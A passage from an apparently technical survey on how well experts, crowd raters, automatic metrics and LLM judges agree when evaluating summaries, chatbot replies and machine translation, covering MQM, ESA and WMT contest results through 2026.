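Ambiguity complicates the earlier model of noise and shared bias, which assumes that each text has one true quality. If two labels are equally defensible, a rater who disagrees with the expert hasn't necessarily made an error. Averaging more ratings won't determine which label to use, though clearer instructions might.

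The study is weaker evidence about experts. Nakamura and colleagues note that they had no training for the tasks and didn't discuss difficult cases, so the results don't show how models compare with trained coders. GPT-5.5 helped write the instructions and was also one of the models tested, but three other studies with their original instructions gave similar results. The crowd workers labelled only 20 texts per study, half with the most agreement among the models and half with the least. Their results aren't directly comparable with those in the table, which cover 100 randomly chosen texts per study.

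### Chat answers

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench, a chatbot test with 80 questions, each with a follow-up. A person or a language model reads two chatbots' answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. Researchers can use the human votes to check how well a language model's judgments match people's, but a vote shows only which answer the rater preferred, not what either answer got wrong.

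Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three LLM judges on this test three times each with the same settings and found them inconsistent. Even the most consistent, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. In a separate test on factual errors in summaries, taking the majority verdict of three runs raised each model's accuracy by 1 to 3 percentage points. Turning off random word choice lowered accuracy slightly, so a judge that always gives the same answer is not necessarily more accurate.

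Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, provide a fuller comparison of experts, non-experts and models. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reply to Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. Raters then scored how far each reply did three things:

- **Soothe:** comfort the user
- **Reframe:** suggest another way of seeing the situation
- **Endorse:** agree with the user's account of events or moral judgement of others

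The experts were two annotators from a university's counselling programme. The non-experts were 94 American adults on Prolific. Each rated three replies to one post, so each reply received about three ratings. Two language models, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, also scored the replies. The table shows quadratic-weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that gives larger disagreements more weight.

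| Raters compared | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts' average and experts' average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3.8-Max and experts' average | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 and experts' average | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| One expert and the other | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |

The first three rows can be compared directly because they use the same statistic and the same 60 replies (59 for Qwen). The last row is not directly comparable, and Chi and colleagues warn against concluding that the models outperformed the experts, since agreement with an average can be higher than agreement between two individuals.

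The researchers chose the replies to cover a wide range of Qwen's scores for Endorse, which may have helped Qwen. Claude did equally well, so this choice probably does not explain the models' lead. The non-experts used a simplified version of the scoring guide.

The gap between the models and the non-experts may come mostly from noise. Chi and colleagues estimate the reliability of a single non-expert at 0.29 for Soothe, 0.27 for Reframe and 0.08 for Endorse. If one rater has reliability $\rho$, the average of $k$ raters has a reliability of

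$$\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

and its correlation with any other score cannot exceed the square root of that. With three raters, the limits are 0.74 for Soothe, 0.73 for Reframe and 0.45 for Endorse. Dividing the observed agreement by these limits gives a rough estimate of what an unlimited number of non-experts would achieve, if kappa behaves like a correlation. The results are 0.71, 0.70 and 0.90, at least as good as the models' average on all three.

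The figure for Endorse is very uncertain because the confidence interval for the reliability estimate runs from −0.01 to 0.19. If the reliability were 0.19, the figure would be 0.64, the same as the models' average. The study therefore shows that one language model comes closer to these experts than three non-experts do. It does not show that non-experts in general cannot recognise endorsement. With a reliability of 0.08 per rater, each reply would need about 46 raters for their average rating to reach a reliability of 0.8.

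The non-experts, by majority vote, found 18 of the 30 cases of endorsement that both experts had marked. They also rated friend-style replies about as helpful as therapist-style ones, although the models detected more endorsement in the friend-style replies. Helpfulness ratings therefore cannot replace ratings of specific behaviour, however many people give them.

### Whether LLM judges side with experts

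Bavaresco and colleagues tested 11 language models from 2024 on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with human ratings or labels. On the datasets with graded ratings, every model correlated better with non-experts than with experts, which seems to contradict the results above. The researchers suggest that non-experts and models may both rely on superficial features of a text while experts apply stricter criteria, but they call this explanation speculative.

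However, the difference between those averages could come entirely from the tasks, because the experts and non-experts rated different texts. The non-experts mostly judged whether a reply fitted a conversation or how good a news summary was, while the experts judged translations, chatbot replies and chains of reasoning. GPT-4o's correlations ranged from 0.59 to 0.69 with non-experts and from 0.17 to 0.82 with experts.

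Only one dataset in the collection, on the safety of chatbot replies, has separate results for experts and crowd workers on the same texts. GPT-4o's kappa was −0.20 with the experts and −0.22 with the crowd. The other models' results were also close to zero or negative, partly because the models rarely labelled replies as safe. Since the models agreed with neither group, this dataset cannot show whether models agree more with experts or with crowd workers.

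In the two newer studies where experts and non-experts rated the same texts, models agreed more with the experts. For *SummEval*, removing the crowd's ratings raised the correlation from 0.41 to 0.69. For emotional support, the models' agreement was between 0.30 and 0.42 with the non-experts' average and at least 0.63 with the experts' average. That comparison is slightly uneven because it used all 90 replies for the non-experts but only 60 for the experts, and the non-experts' averages were noisier. Still, the newer evidence gives little reason to think that LLM judges generally agree more with non-experts.

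### The studies side by side

| Study | Experts who set the standard | Non-experts | Automatic judge | Agreement with experts | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gillick and Liu, summaries | Eight judges, one per summary | Two workers per summary | None | Crowd: tau 0.50 on systems | Two |
| *SummEval*, summaries | Average of three summarisation researchers | Average of five workers | ROUGE, chrF and others | Crowd: near 0 on summaries; chrF: tau 0.40 to 0.59 on systems | Three, with different statistics |
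| Haldar and Hockenmaier, same summaries | Same three researchers | Same five workers | Three LLM judges | Crowd: at most 0.247; LLMs: somewhat higher | Three |
| Cong and colleagues, same summaries | Same three researchers | Same workers, pooled with the experts | Seven larger LLM judges | LLMs: 0.69 with experts, 0.41 with everyone | Three, indirectly |
| *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* | One auditor | Human annotators, majority of three rounds | GPT-4o | GPT-4o higher on almost every measure | Three |
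| Karpinska and colleagues, stories | Three English teachers | Three workers per story | None | Crowd found less difference between human and GPT-2 stories | Two |
| Chiang and Lee, stories | Average of three English teachers | None | Four LLM judges | text-davinci-003: tau 0.12 to 0.43 | Two |
| Gilardi and colleagues, labels | Trained annotators | Mechanical Turk workers | ChatGPT | ChatGPT about 25 points more accurate | Three |
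| Nakamura and colleagues, labels | Three PhD students, not treated as correct | 165 crowd workers | 13 LLMs | LLMs: mostly 0.29 to 0.64; crowd: lower | Three |
| Chi and colleagues, emotional support | Average of two counselling annotators | Average of about three Prolific raters | Two LLM judges | Non-experts: 0.41 to 0.53; LLMs: 0.63 to 0.72 | Three |
| Bavaresco and colleagues, 20 datasets | Varied | Varied | 11 LLMs | LLMs correlated better with non-experts on graded ratings | Three, mostly on different texts |

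## Metrics compared with the experts themselves

Most of the studies so far treat the experts' scores as correct without measuring how good the experts are. If a second group of experts has rated the same texts, researchers can measure its agreement with the first group as they would a metric's. Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025), in *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, did this for seven sets of translations. The best metrics often agreed with the first group's scores about as closely as other professionals did, and sometimes more closely.

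### People and metrics in one ranking

The test sets come from the 2020 contest data that professional translators re-rated and from the WMT contests of 2022 to 2024. In each set, one group's MQM annotations serve as the standard. The other groups' annotations, some made with MQM and some with simpler protocols, serve as human baselines for comparison with the metrics. Proietti and colleagues left out the 2020 crowd ratings, so all the human baselines come from professionals.

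WMT divides its rating work among many people. If the same translator contributed to both the standard and a baseline, the baseline would look too good, because it would partly reflect that translator's agreement with themselves. The researchers therefore looked for the largest set of segments whose raters could be split into groups with no members in common. For English–German in 2020, this left 681 of 1,418 segments.

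To compare rankings of whole systems, they used soft pairwise accuracy (SPA). For each pair of systems, a significance test gives a p-value near 0 if the scores clearly favour one system, near 1 if they clearly favour the other, and near 0.5 if they favour neither. SPA is the average over all pairs of

$$1 - |p_{\text{standard}} - p_{\text{evaluator}}|$$

If the standard's p-value is 0.02 and a metric's is 0.40, the metric gets 0.62 for that pair, even though both rank the same system higher. A metric with a p-value of 0.55, which ranks the other system slightly higher, still gets 0.47. Even a poor metric therefore scores well above zero, and a control metric that assigned random scores reached 54% and 59% on the two 2023 sets.

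For single segments, the researchers counted how often an evaluator and the standard agreed on which of two translations of the same segment was better, or that they were equally good:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{C + T_{\text{both}}}{C + D + T_{\text{one}} + T_{\text{both}}}$$

$C$ denotes the pairs that both sides rank in the same order, and $D$ those they rank in opposite orders. $T_{\text{both}}$ denotes the pairs that both sides score as ties, and $T_{\text{one}}$ those that only one side scores as ties. Metrics rarely give two translations exactly the same score, so a calibration step sets a threshold for each evaluator and treats smaller differences as ties.

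The table shows the best human baseline and the best metric on each test set, in percent.

| Test set | Segments | Systems: human | Systems: metric | Single segments: human | Single segments: metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 English–German | 681 | 96.5 | 86.8 | 58.9 | 51.7 |
| 2020 Chinese–English | 895 | 92.1 | 72.6 | 55.7 | 50.7 |
| 2022 English–German | 583 | 94.5 | 94.9 | 61.1 | 59.3 |
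| 2022 English–Chinese | 1,065 | 87.2 | 87.7 | 47.6 | 48.4 |
| 2023 English–German | 145 | 93.5 | 94.5 | 58.4 | 62.5 |
| 2023 Chinese–English | 687 | 95.5 | 93.2 | 52.9 | 54.6 |
| 2024 English–Spanish | 449 | 80.1 | 86.1 | 63.8 | 69.2 |

In 2020, the professionals clearly outperformed the metrics. From 2022 on, the best metric matched or outperformed them in most comparisons. Many of the differences are not statistically significant, and comparing the best of dozens of metrics with only one to six human baselines per set favors the metrics. The 2024 comparison is also uneven because its only human baseline used Error Span Annotation (ESA), while the standard used MQM.

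The simpler protocols could do very badly even with professional raters. On the 2022 English–German set, ratings from 0 to 100 with labelled quality levels had an SPA of only 66.6%, close to BLEU's 65.0%.

### Why this does not show that metrics equal experts

Proietti and colleagues argue that it is too early to claim human parity. One reason is that the segment-level measure seems to favour evaluators with continuous scores, whereas people give whole numbers or add up a few fixed penalties. The measure can also fail to separate evaluators. With professional SQM ratings as the standard for the 2020 Chinese–English set, every person and metric scored between 65.2% and 65.7%. That would happen if calibration had turned nearly all pairs into ties.

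Some of the human ratings may also be poor. On the 2023 English–German set, four of the six human baselines fell into the same significance group as BLEU, though with only 145 segments, the test may have been too small to separate them.

The translations may also be too easy to judge. A control metric that uses only the translation, and so cannot check it against the source, had an SPA of 78.5% on the 2024 set, close to the ESA annotators' 80.1%. On single segments it scored higher than they did, 66.4% to 63.8%. Proietti and colleagues suspect that these translations differ mostly in minor points of fluency.

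Changing the standard changed which metrics scored well, but it did not restore the experts' lead. The 2023 English–German data include three MQM panels from the same contest, here on a larger set of 376 segments. The metric BLEURT-20 ranked systems better than any other evaluator when the second panel was the standard, with an SPA of 97.1%, but came 15th, at 94.2%, when the third panel was the standard.

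### The agreement ceiling

Once a metric agrees with an expert as well as another expert does, a further gain in agreement may mean that the metric measures text quality better, or that it reproduces the habits of the raters whose scores serve as the standard. Proietti and colleagues mention a metric that reached exceptionally high agreement after its developers optimised it to match the raters.

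The earlier model of rating error shows why agreement alone cannot answer this question. Suppose an expert's rating is the sum of true quality (variance 1), a bias shared by the expert's group (variance 0.5) and individual noise (variance 0.5). A second group has a separate bias with the same variance. The table shows how strongly each of three judges would correlate with a single expert from each group.

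| Judge | Expert from group A | Expert from group B |
|---|---|---|
| Another expert from group A | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| A metric that measures quality perfectly | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| A metric that also copies group A's bias | 0.87 | 0.58 |

When metrics are scored against group A's ratings, the perfect metric scores lower than an ordinary colleague, and the imitator scores higher than both. Comparing the imitator with group B's ratings shows that it is only imitating group A. A metric can therefore exceed human agreement without judging text better than people do, and a metric that only matches human agreement may have no real room for improvement.

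One result in the 2023 English–German data fits this pattern. Two of the MQM baselines came from the same annotation campaign as the standard and reached SPAs of 93.2% and 93.5%, while a third, from a separate campaign, reached 88.9%. Its agreement on single segments was 46.7%, against about 58% for the other two. The raters in the separate campaign may have had different habits, but they may also have been less careful.

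### How far professionals agree under MQM

Even professionals who follow the same instructions agree only moderately. Using three rounds of MQM annotation from 2023, Almaghout and colleagues found that Krippendorff's alpha for the scores was well below 0.667, a common minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions. When they replaced each human round in turn with each of four language models, agreement fell significantly in every case except Gemini 2.5 Flash on Chinese–English, where it matched the agreement among humans.

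Agreement was much lower on the details. F1 between two professionals was 0.37 for mistranslations, 0.19 for awkward wording, 0.18 for grammar and only 0.10 for deciding that a segment contained no errors. On that last judgment, one model, Qwen3.5, agreed with the professionals significantly better than they agreed with each other, with an F1 of 0.15. The segments are often several paragraphs long, so they nearly always contain a phrase that one translator would mark and another would accept.

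Metrics have much more room to improve at locating errors than at ranking systems. Almaghout and colleagues cite WMT's 2025 contest, where the best automatic systems had a character-level F1 of 9% to 13% against the standard, while human annotators reached 47%.

A metric's agreement with human ratings is also hard to compare across subject areas without a human baseline. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* used the same annotators and the same six translation systems for news and for two technical fields. Most of the metrics' apparent robustness on unfamiliar text disappeared once the study adjusted for how well the annotators agreed with each other.

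### Accuracy against fluency

An MQM score adds up penalties for meaning and fluency errors, but the two don't influence the ranking equally. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (Shayegh, Peter and colleagues, 2025) splits the MQM scores from five WMT test sets into these two parts. In 26% to 33% of system pairs, one system was more accurate and the other more fluent, so a metric with a single score could match only one of the two rankings.

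Whichever part varies more between systems has more influence on the total. Averaged over the five sets, the variance was 0.36 for accuracy and 0.12 for fluency. If the two were independent, a metric that measured only accuracy, and did so perfectly, would correlate with the total at

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.36}{0.36+0.12}} \approx 0.87$$

A perfect measure of fluency alone would reach only 0.50. In the real data, ranking systems by accuracy put 96% of system pairs in the same order as the full MQM score, and ranking them by fluency put 76% in the same order.

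Part of this reflects the experts' view that errors of meaning are more serious. The rest depends on which systems entered the contest. When Shayegh and colleagues replaced the real systems with artificial ones that differed mainly in fluency, the fluency ranking matched the full score on 82% of pairs, while the accuracy ranking matched it on only 62%, even though the experts' annotations and penalties had not changed. A metric's rank can therefore change with the systems in the contest, even if the scores it gives each translation stay the same.

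### Slower and more skilled annotators

In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2025), Popov, Negodin and colleagues suspected that WMT's annotators worked too fast to find subtle errors. They hired 13 professional translators, selected through tests and interviews, to rate eight English–Russian translations of 497 segments from the 2024 contest. Under their protocol, RATE, a translator marks each error, assigns it one of about ten categories, rates its severity from 1 to 5, and then scores accuracy and fluency separately. A second group, who were fluent in English but did not need translation experience, annotated the same texts using ESA.

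| | WMT's annotators (ESA) | Second group (ESA) | Professional translators (RATE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per segment | 34 seconds | 2.46 minutes | 6.31 minutes |
| Errors per segment | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |
| Share of RATE errors found | 21% | 52% | |

Two automatic systems found 33% and 44% of the RATE errors, more than WMT's annotators but fewer than the second group.

Popov and colleagues conclude that the choice of annotators may matter more than the protocol. The difference between the two ESA groups supports this, since both followed nearly the same instructions. The comparison with RATE is less clear because both the annotators and the protocol changed. Finding more errors also doesn't prove that annotators are right, and the researchers concede that they have no objective measure of annotation quality.

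The RATE data also show how much the choice of formula matters. Errors of form were almost twice as common as errors of meaning but milder, with an average severity of 2.7 compared with 3.9. The human translation came first of the eight on the average of the accuracy and fluency scores, though by less than a tenth of a point. It came second when Popov and colleagues added up the severities, and third under the usual MQM penalties. The same translators read the same texts for all three results, so a metric that ranked the human translation first would agree with them only under the first formula.

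### Giving annotators a second look

In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) had professionals revise existing annotations to try to improve the standard. They used 247 Chinese–English and 100 English–German segments from the 2023 contest's news translations. Three translators first annotated each document independently. One then revised their own work, and the other two revised each other's. Two of the three also revised annotations from automatic systems. None of the translators knew where the annotations they were revising came from.

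Translators who revised their own annotations kept more than 80% of their original error annotations unchanged, but added 30% more for Chinese–English and 41% for English–German. They had therefore overlooked many errors the first time, rather than deciding not to mark them.

The next table shows how often two groups with no members in common agreed on which of two translations was better, or agreed that the translations were equally good.

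| | Chinese–English | English–German |
|---|---|---|
| Neither group's annotations revised | 0.53 to 0.54 | 0.57 to 0.58 |
| One group's revised | 0.53 to 0.55 | 0.59 to 0.61 |
| Both groups' revised | 0.57 | 0.65 to 0.66 |

The experts in *SummEval* could see each other's scores in their second round, but these two groups had no contact, so they could not have converged by compromising. A bias shared by all the translators could still contribute to the rise.

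Annotators revising existing annotations may accept whatever they see. To test this, Riley and colleagues inserted fake major errors into one document per language pair. Translators left 13% of these errors unchanged for Chinese–English and 25% for English–German, and one translator kept 79%. Even so, starting from automatic annotations improved agreement with the human-only revisions in nearly every comparison and took slightly less time than annotating from scratch.

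### Error Span Annotation and the 2026 contest

ESA drops MQM's error categories to save money. Raters also choose the overall score themselves, so no fixed formula is used to weight a clumsy phrase relative to a mistranslation. WMT compares systems by that overall score, not by the marked errors.

In one version of ESA, an automatic system marks likely errors before annotators begin. Almaghout and colleagues cite an experiment in which this raised the number of marked errors from 0.5 to 1.6 per segment and cut the annotation budget by 24%. If such annotations became the standard for judging metrics, a metric related to that system would have an unfair advantage wherever annotators left the system's suggestions unchanged.

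In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) show raters several translations of the same document side by side. Professional translators used this method to rate English–Japanese translations from ten sources, one of them human. Showing three translations at once instead of one cut the time per segment from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds. The average difference between two raters' scores for the same translation fell from 20 points to 17. But the raters also marked fewer errors, 1.5 per segment instead of 1.9, so they may have become more consistent partly by reading less closely.

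WMT planned its 2026 human evaluation around this method. In earlier years it had used metrics to drop weak systems before human evaluation, so the metrics partly determined the data used to judge them. For 2026 it planned to have people rate every system except obviously bad outliers, using dynamic sampling to make this affordable. *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026) describes the contest's annotation tool, which has an option to direct most of the ratings to the systems currently leading. This identifies the best systems sooner but leaves less evidence about the weaker ones.

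The 2026 metrics contest uses the contrastive ESA scores as its standard. Its references, where they exist, are machine translations that people have edited or that a program has selected and checked. A metric that uses them may therefore give higher scores to machine-like wording.

### When experts disagree for good reasons

All these efforts treat disagreement mainly as something to reduce. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) argue that it can reflect real differences in professional judgement, in which case a single correct score may not exist. They studied nine experts who scored business proposals on qualities such as innovativeness and market size, and tried to get a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, to reproduce each expert's scores.

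Without examples, the model matched the expert's score 2% to 34% of the time, depending on the expert. Training it on a few of that expert's own scores raised this to between 22% and 46%. Telling the model the expert's stated criteria usually didn't help, and with one method of adapting the model, including the criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they cannot put into words, but note that the experts wrote down their criteria only after scoring, so the criteria may be rationalisations.

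This is fairly weak evidence that the disagreement is legitimate. A model can match an expert more often just by learning how strict that expert is. For one expert, two different methods produced the same accuracy, 43.54%, as they would if both had learned to repeat the expert's most common score. Judging market size is also more subjective than judging whether "Italian" has been changed to "Spanish".

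For translation, there is good evidence that experts' ratings share a signal despite their differences. In Proietti and colleagues' data, separate MQM panels reached SPAs of 81% to 96% with the standard, well above the random control. In the re-annotation experiment, some disagreement between translators disappeared when they looked again, so that part was not a settled difference of opinion. Disagreement remained on roughly a third of English–German pairs, and could reflect either taste or further oversights.

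Agreement with the experts was higher for serious errors. In *Beyond Prompts* (2026), a human baseline measured against the RATE annotations found 47% of all the errors that the professional translators had marked, but 65% of those with a severity of 4 or 5. Scoring accuracy and fluency separately did not improve agreement. The human baseline picked the better of two translations 75% of the time by MQM score, but only 67% of the time for accuracy alone and 70% for fluency.

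## Conditions under which metrics fail

Metrics matched professional translators on test sets in English, German, Chinese and Spanish, which all have plenty of training text. The metrics' agreement with human ratings can fall sharply when the subject, the language or the origin of the translations changes. The WMT contests of 2025 and 2026 provide the broadest evidence of this because they covered many more languages.

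### The 2025 and 2026 contests

In 2025, Lavie and colleagues compared 48 automatic evaluators on long passages that a program had picked for being hard to translate. The table shows the evaluators' average agreement with human ratings over the 14 language pairs that had references. It uses the same two measures as the previous section, SPA for systems and pairwise accuracy for single segments.

| Evaluator | Type | Systems | Single segments |
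|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Large LLM judge | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 | Large LLM judge | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| Mistral 7B | Small LLM judge | 0.527 | 0.274 |
| YiSi-1 | Word similarity to a reference | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Character overlap with a reference | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| MetricX-25 | Learned metric | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| COMET-22 | Learned metric | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| CometKiwi-22 | Learned metric without a reference | 0.526 | 0.484 |
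| Control | Sees only the translation | 0.572 | 0.494 |

Large LLM judges were best at ranking systems, while simple comparison with a reference was best at ordering translations of the same segment. Learned metrics, which had led in earlier years, were best at neither task. CometKiwi-22, which scores a translation against its source, did worse than a control metric that does not use the source.

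Lavie and colleagues call the result surprising and don't settle on a cause. Replacing SPA with a plain count of correctly ordered systems hardly changed the scores, so the system-level measure doesn't explain the result. The segment-level measure appears to favor continuous scores, which may have hurt the LLM judges, since a language model that gives most translations an 85 or 90 produces many ties.

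A year later, the split had disappeared. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's translation team, reproduces some of the organisers' results for eight language pairs.

| Evaluator | Single segments | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| COMET-22 | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.540 | 0.822 |
| gemba-poly (Llama 3.3 70B) | 0.510 | 0.884 |
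| CometKiwi-22 | 0.426 | 0.724 |

The best LLM judges now lead at both levels. It is hard to say how much of this comes from better models, because the organisers also changed the segment-level measure, which now correlates differences in score instead of counting correctly ordered pairs. The human protocol and the references were also new, and WMT (2026) marks 11 of the contest's 21 language pairs as new.

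*Hy-MT3* concludes that all LLM judges clearly beat conventional metrics, but its table puts gemba-poly below chrF on both measures. Size doesn't seem to determine how well a model judges quality either. Machine Translate's *WMT26* page lists the organisers' findings under the title *Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators*, so some smaller models must have done well.

### Unfamiliar subjects

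Learned metrics are trained on rated examples, and WMT's examples are mostly news and other general text. *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains* (Zouhar, Ding and colleagues, 2024) tested whether metrics trained this way also work on medical text. Linguists with medical experience used MQM to annotate about 25,000 translated segments of biomedical abstracts in 11 translation directions.

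Correlations from two test sets aren't directly comparable, because the translations in one set may be easier to tell apart. The researchers therefore measured how far each metric's correlation exceeded the average for BLEU, chrF and a third word-based metric on each set. For learned metrics, this margin was much smaller on biomedical text than on WMT's text, and for some it disappeared. BERTScore, which isn't trained on human ratings, showed no such drop.

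COMET and BERTScore both start from the language model XLM-R, so Zouhar and colleagues could compare them to look for the source of COMET's weakness on biomedical text. Training XLM-R further on biomedical text improved BERTScore but not COMET, so the weakness seems to come from the stage at which COMET learns from human ratings. Biomedical ratings raised COMET's tau on biomedical segments from 0.287 to 0.313 with 1,000 ratings and to 0.328 with 6,000.

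COMET was still the best metric on biomedical text in absolute terms, so these results don't justify going back to BLEU. They also depend on the assumption that word-based metrics work equally well in both fields, which may not hold because 72% of the biomedical segments contained no errors, compared with 45% of the WMT segments. The study predates current LLM judges, but the newer comparison of news with two technical fields, described in the previous section, supports the same conclusion.

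A team that moves to a new field can check for this problem by testing whether a learned metric still beats chrF on a small set of expert ratings. If it doesn't, the metric's training on human ratings no longer helps in that field.

### Languages with little data

In the 2025 WMT contest, many translations into some languages were useless. Systems that were supposed to translate into Egyptian Arabic often produced Modern Standard Arabic, and some wrote Serbian in Latin letters when the task required Cyrillic. These systems had passed WMT's automatic filter and gone on to human evaluation.

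Lavie and colleagues tested how well each evaluator identified "catastrophic" translations, which a human annotator had scored below 10 out of 100. The table gives each evaluator's F1 score in percent, which is high only if the evaluator flags most of the catastrophic translations and few others.

| Evaluator | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human annotator | 98 | 78 | 86 | 46 |
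| Claude 4 | 77 | 61 | 73 | 49 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84 | 39 | 74 | 54 |
| MetricX-25 | 77 | 37 | 49 | 42 |
| chrF | 80 | 36 | 17 | 41 |
| Control that sees only the source | 76 | 18 | 8 | 26 |

The Arabic scores are less impressive than they look, because a control with no access to the translation gets 76%. This is apparently because well over half of the Arabic translations were catastrophic, so flagging every translation is enough for that score. Claude 4 and MetricX-25 scored only one point higher. In Icelandic, where output in the wrong language was not a major problem, the two large LLM judges did slightly better than the second annotator.

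All these figures overstate the evaluators' performance, because the researchers chose the cutoff for each one that worked best on the same data. A likely reason for the failures is that a text in the wrong dialect or script can still be fluent and have the right meaning. A program that identifies scripts would catch the Serbian cases before any metric ran, but dialects are harder to identify.

Metrics based on word overlap can fail in languages where several wordings are normal. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) had two native speakers rate 50 machine translations into Wolof. Their ratings of meaning had a correlation of only 0.12 with METEOR, a metric that compares a translation's words with those of a reference. The study attributes this to speakers readily accepting borrowed words and alternative terms that the reference doesn't contain. With 50 sentences,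 the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.16 to 0.39, so the true correlation could be weak or absent.

The same score can also indicate different quality in different languages. *XQ-MEval* (2026) built artificial translations of controlled quality in several languages and found that nine metrics gave translations of equal quality different scores depending on the language. Averaging a system's scores across languages therefore gives results that conflict with human judgement. A fixed pass mark is unreliable across languages for the same reason.

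In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) had to use older data to choose a cutoff for WMT's new task of detecting segments without errors, although the 2026 contest used a new rating protocol and new languages. They therefore preferred prompts whose accuracy changed little when the cutoff moved, even if another prompt had a slightly higher peak accuracy.

Garland and Berger had no rated translations for Northern Sámi, and neither of them speaks the language. They took 2,000 segments, treated half as correct, and damaged the other half with random punctuation, missing or added words, and pieces of the source. They state that this is not equivalent to real test data. A judge could pass such a test without being able to recognise a fluent mistranslation. When nobody on a team can read the target language, a good score on artificial errors should carry little weight.

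### Poor references

Any metric that compares a translation with a reference treats the reference as correct. In the 2025 contest, annotators rated the references along with the machine translations. The reference ranked first for translations into Estonian, Icelandic and Egyptian Arabic, among others. But the English–Russian reference tied for ninth to eleventh place among 19 entries, and the references for English–Chinese and Czech–German did no better.

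Lavie and colleagues compared each evaluator's average system-level agreement in languages with good references and languages with poor ones. With poor references, agreement was lower by 0.163 for YiSi-1, 0.152 for chrF and 0.151 for BLEU, but by only 0.043 for COMET-22. For several LLM judges that use no reference, agreement was between 0.14 and 0.20 higher in the languages with poor references.

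Those gains can't come from the references, which these judges never saw. They more likely arose because the poor references happened to be in Russian, Chinese and German, which language models handle better than Estonian or Icelandic. If so, the fall for the word-based metrics is stronger evidence that poor references hurt them, because it happened in the languages that were otherwise easier.

Including the reference, unlabelled, among the translations that experts rate shows whether it is good enough for a metric to rely on. If it doesn't rank at or near the top, a metric that depends on it will penalise systems for translating better than the reference.

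### Small differences between good translations

If a new version of a translation system scores 1.5 BLEU points higher than the old one, the difference will probably be statistically significant on the BLEU scores, but human ratings may well show no significant difference. Lavie and colleagues estimated how large a lead must be to have an 80% chance of significance, first on the metric's own scores and then on human ratings.

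| Evaluator | Lead needed on its own scores | Lead needed to match human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.87 | 3.0 |
| chrF | 0.66 | 2.8 |
| COMET-22 | 0.0041 | 0.017 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.64 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.5 | 6.1 |

For these evaluators, the second figure is three to five times the first. As with BERTScore earlier, a biased metric's scores can easily pass a significance test. Researchers should therefore use human raters when a lead falls between the two columns. The figures pool 14 language pairs, and the organisers warn against using them in place of significance tests or human evaluation.

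Single sentences are harder still. Tencent's team built an LLM judge, TransRubric, that lists errors and gives a score from 0 to 100. *Hy-MT3* compares it with ten annotators specialised in English, on 217 Chinese or English texts with three candidate translations each. Translation experts revised the annotators' scores, and the average revised score served as the standard.

TransRubric chose the better of two translations 59.9% of the time. The annotators averaged 54.7%, and the best of them reached 61.3%. Guessing would give about 50%, so neither TransRubric nor the typical annotator did much better than chance on these pairs. The annotators had an advantage because the standard came from their own corrected scores.

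TransRubric was far more consistent than the ten people. Its scores for the same translation had a standard deviation of 3.3 points over ten runs, compared with 15.6 points across the people's scores. A user who reruns such a judge will see nearly the same answer each time, even though the judge is wrong on four in ten pairs.

### Literary translation

Literary translators often depart from the source's wording on purpose, and a metric that rewards closeness to the source or to a reference translation will penalize these departures. The 2021 study showed that metrics' agreement with experts falls sharply when the comparison includes human translations, which matter most in literature.

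For *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?*, Zhang, Zhao and Eger (2024) collected more than 2,000 translations in four language pairs, produced by humans and nine machine systems. Students and professional translators judged them with MQM, SQM and a simpler method in which the rater picks the best and worst of a set. Automatic metrics identified the human translation as the better one at most 20% of the time. Guessing would have been right about half the time, so the metrics were biased toward machine translations rather than just noisy.

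*LiTransProQA*, a later paper by an overlapping team (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues), describes the same tendency in existing metrics, which give more weight to mechanical accuracy than to artistic expression and overrate machine translation compared with the work of experienced professionals. The paper proposes an LLM judge that answers a set of questions developed with professional translators.

Experts in literary translation are scarce, which tempts researchers to validate one LLM judge with another. However, judges that share a bias, such as overrating literal prose, can also agree with each other. *Better Literary Translation* (2026) used four judges, two of them versions of Claude, to rank six translation models. The judges agreed on 88.9% of the pairwise rankings, and the paper treats agreement between judges from different families as confirmation that they detect real differences in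 quality. A better check is to add published translations by respected translators to the test. If a judge ranks them below ordinary machine output, it is probably measuring something other than literary quality.

### Systems tuned to the metric

A metric's errors do little harm as long as they fall on all systems alike. That changes when developers use the metric to build a system. The simplest way is to generate several translations of each sentence and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose a system produces these four candidates:

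| Candidate | True quality | Metric's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 78 |
| B | 84 | 82 |
| C | 76 | 84 |
| D | 80 | 76 |

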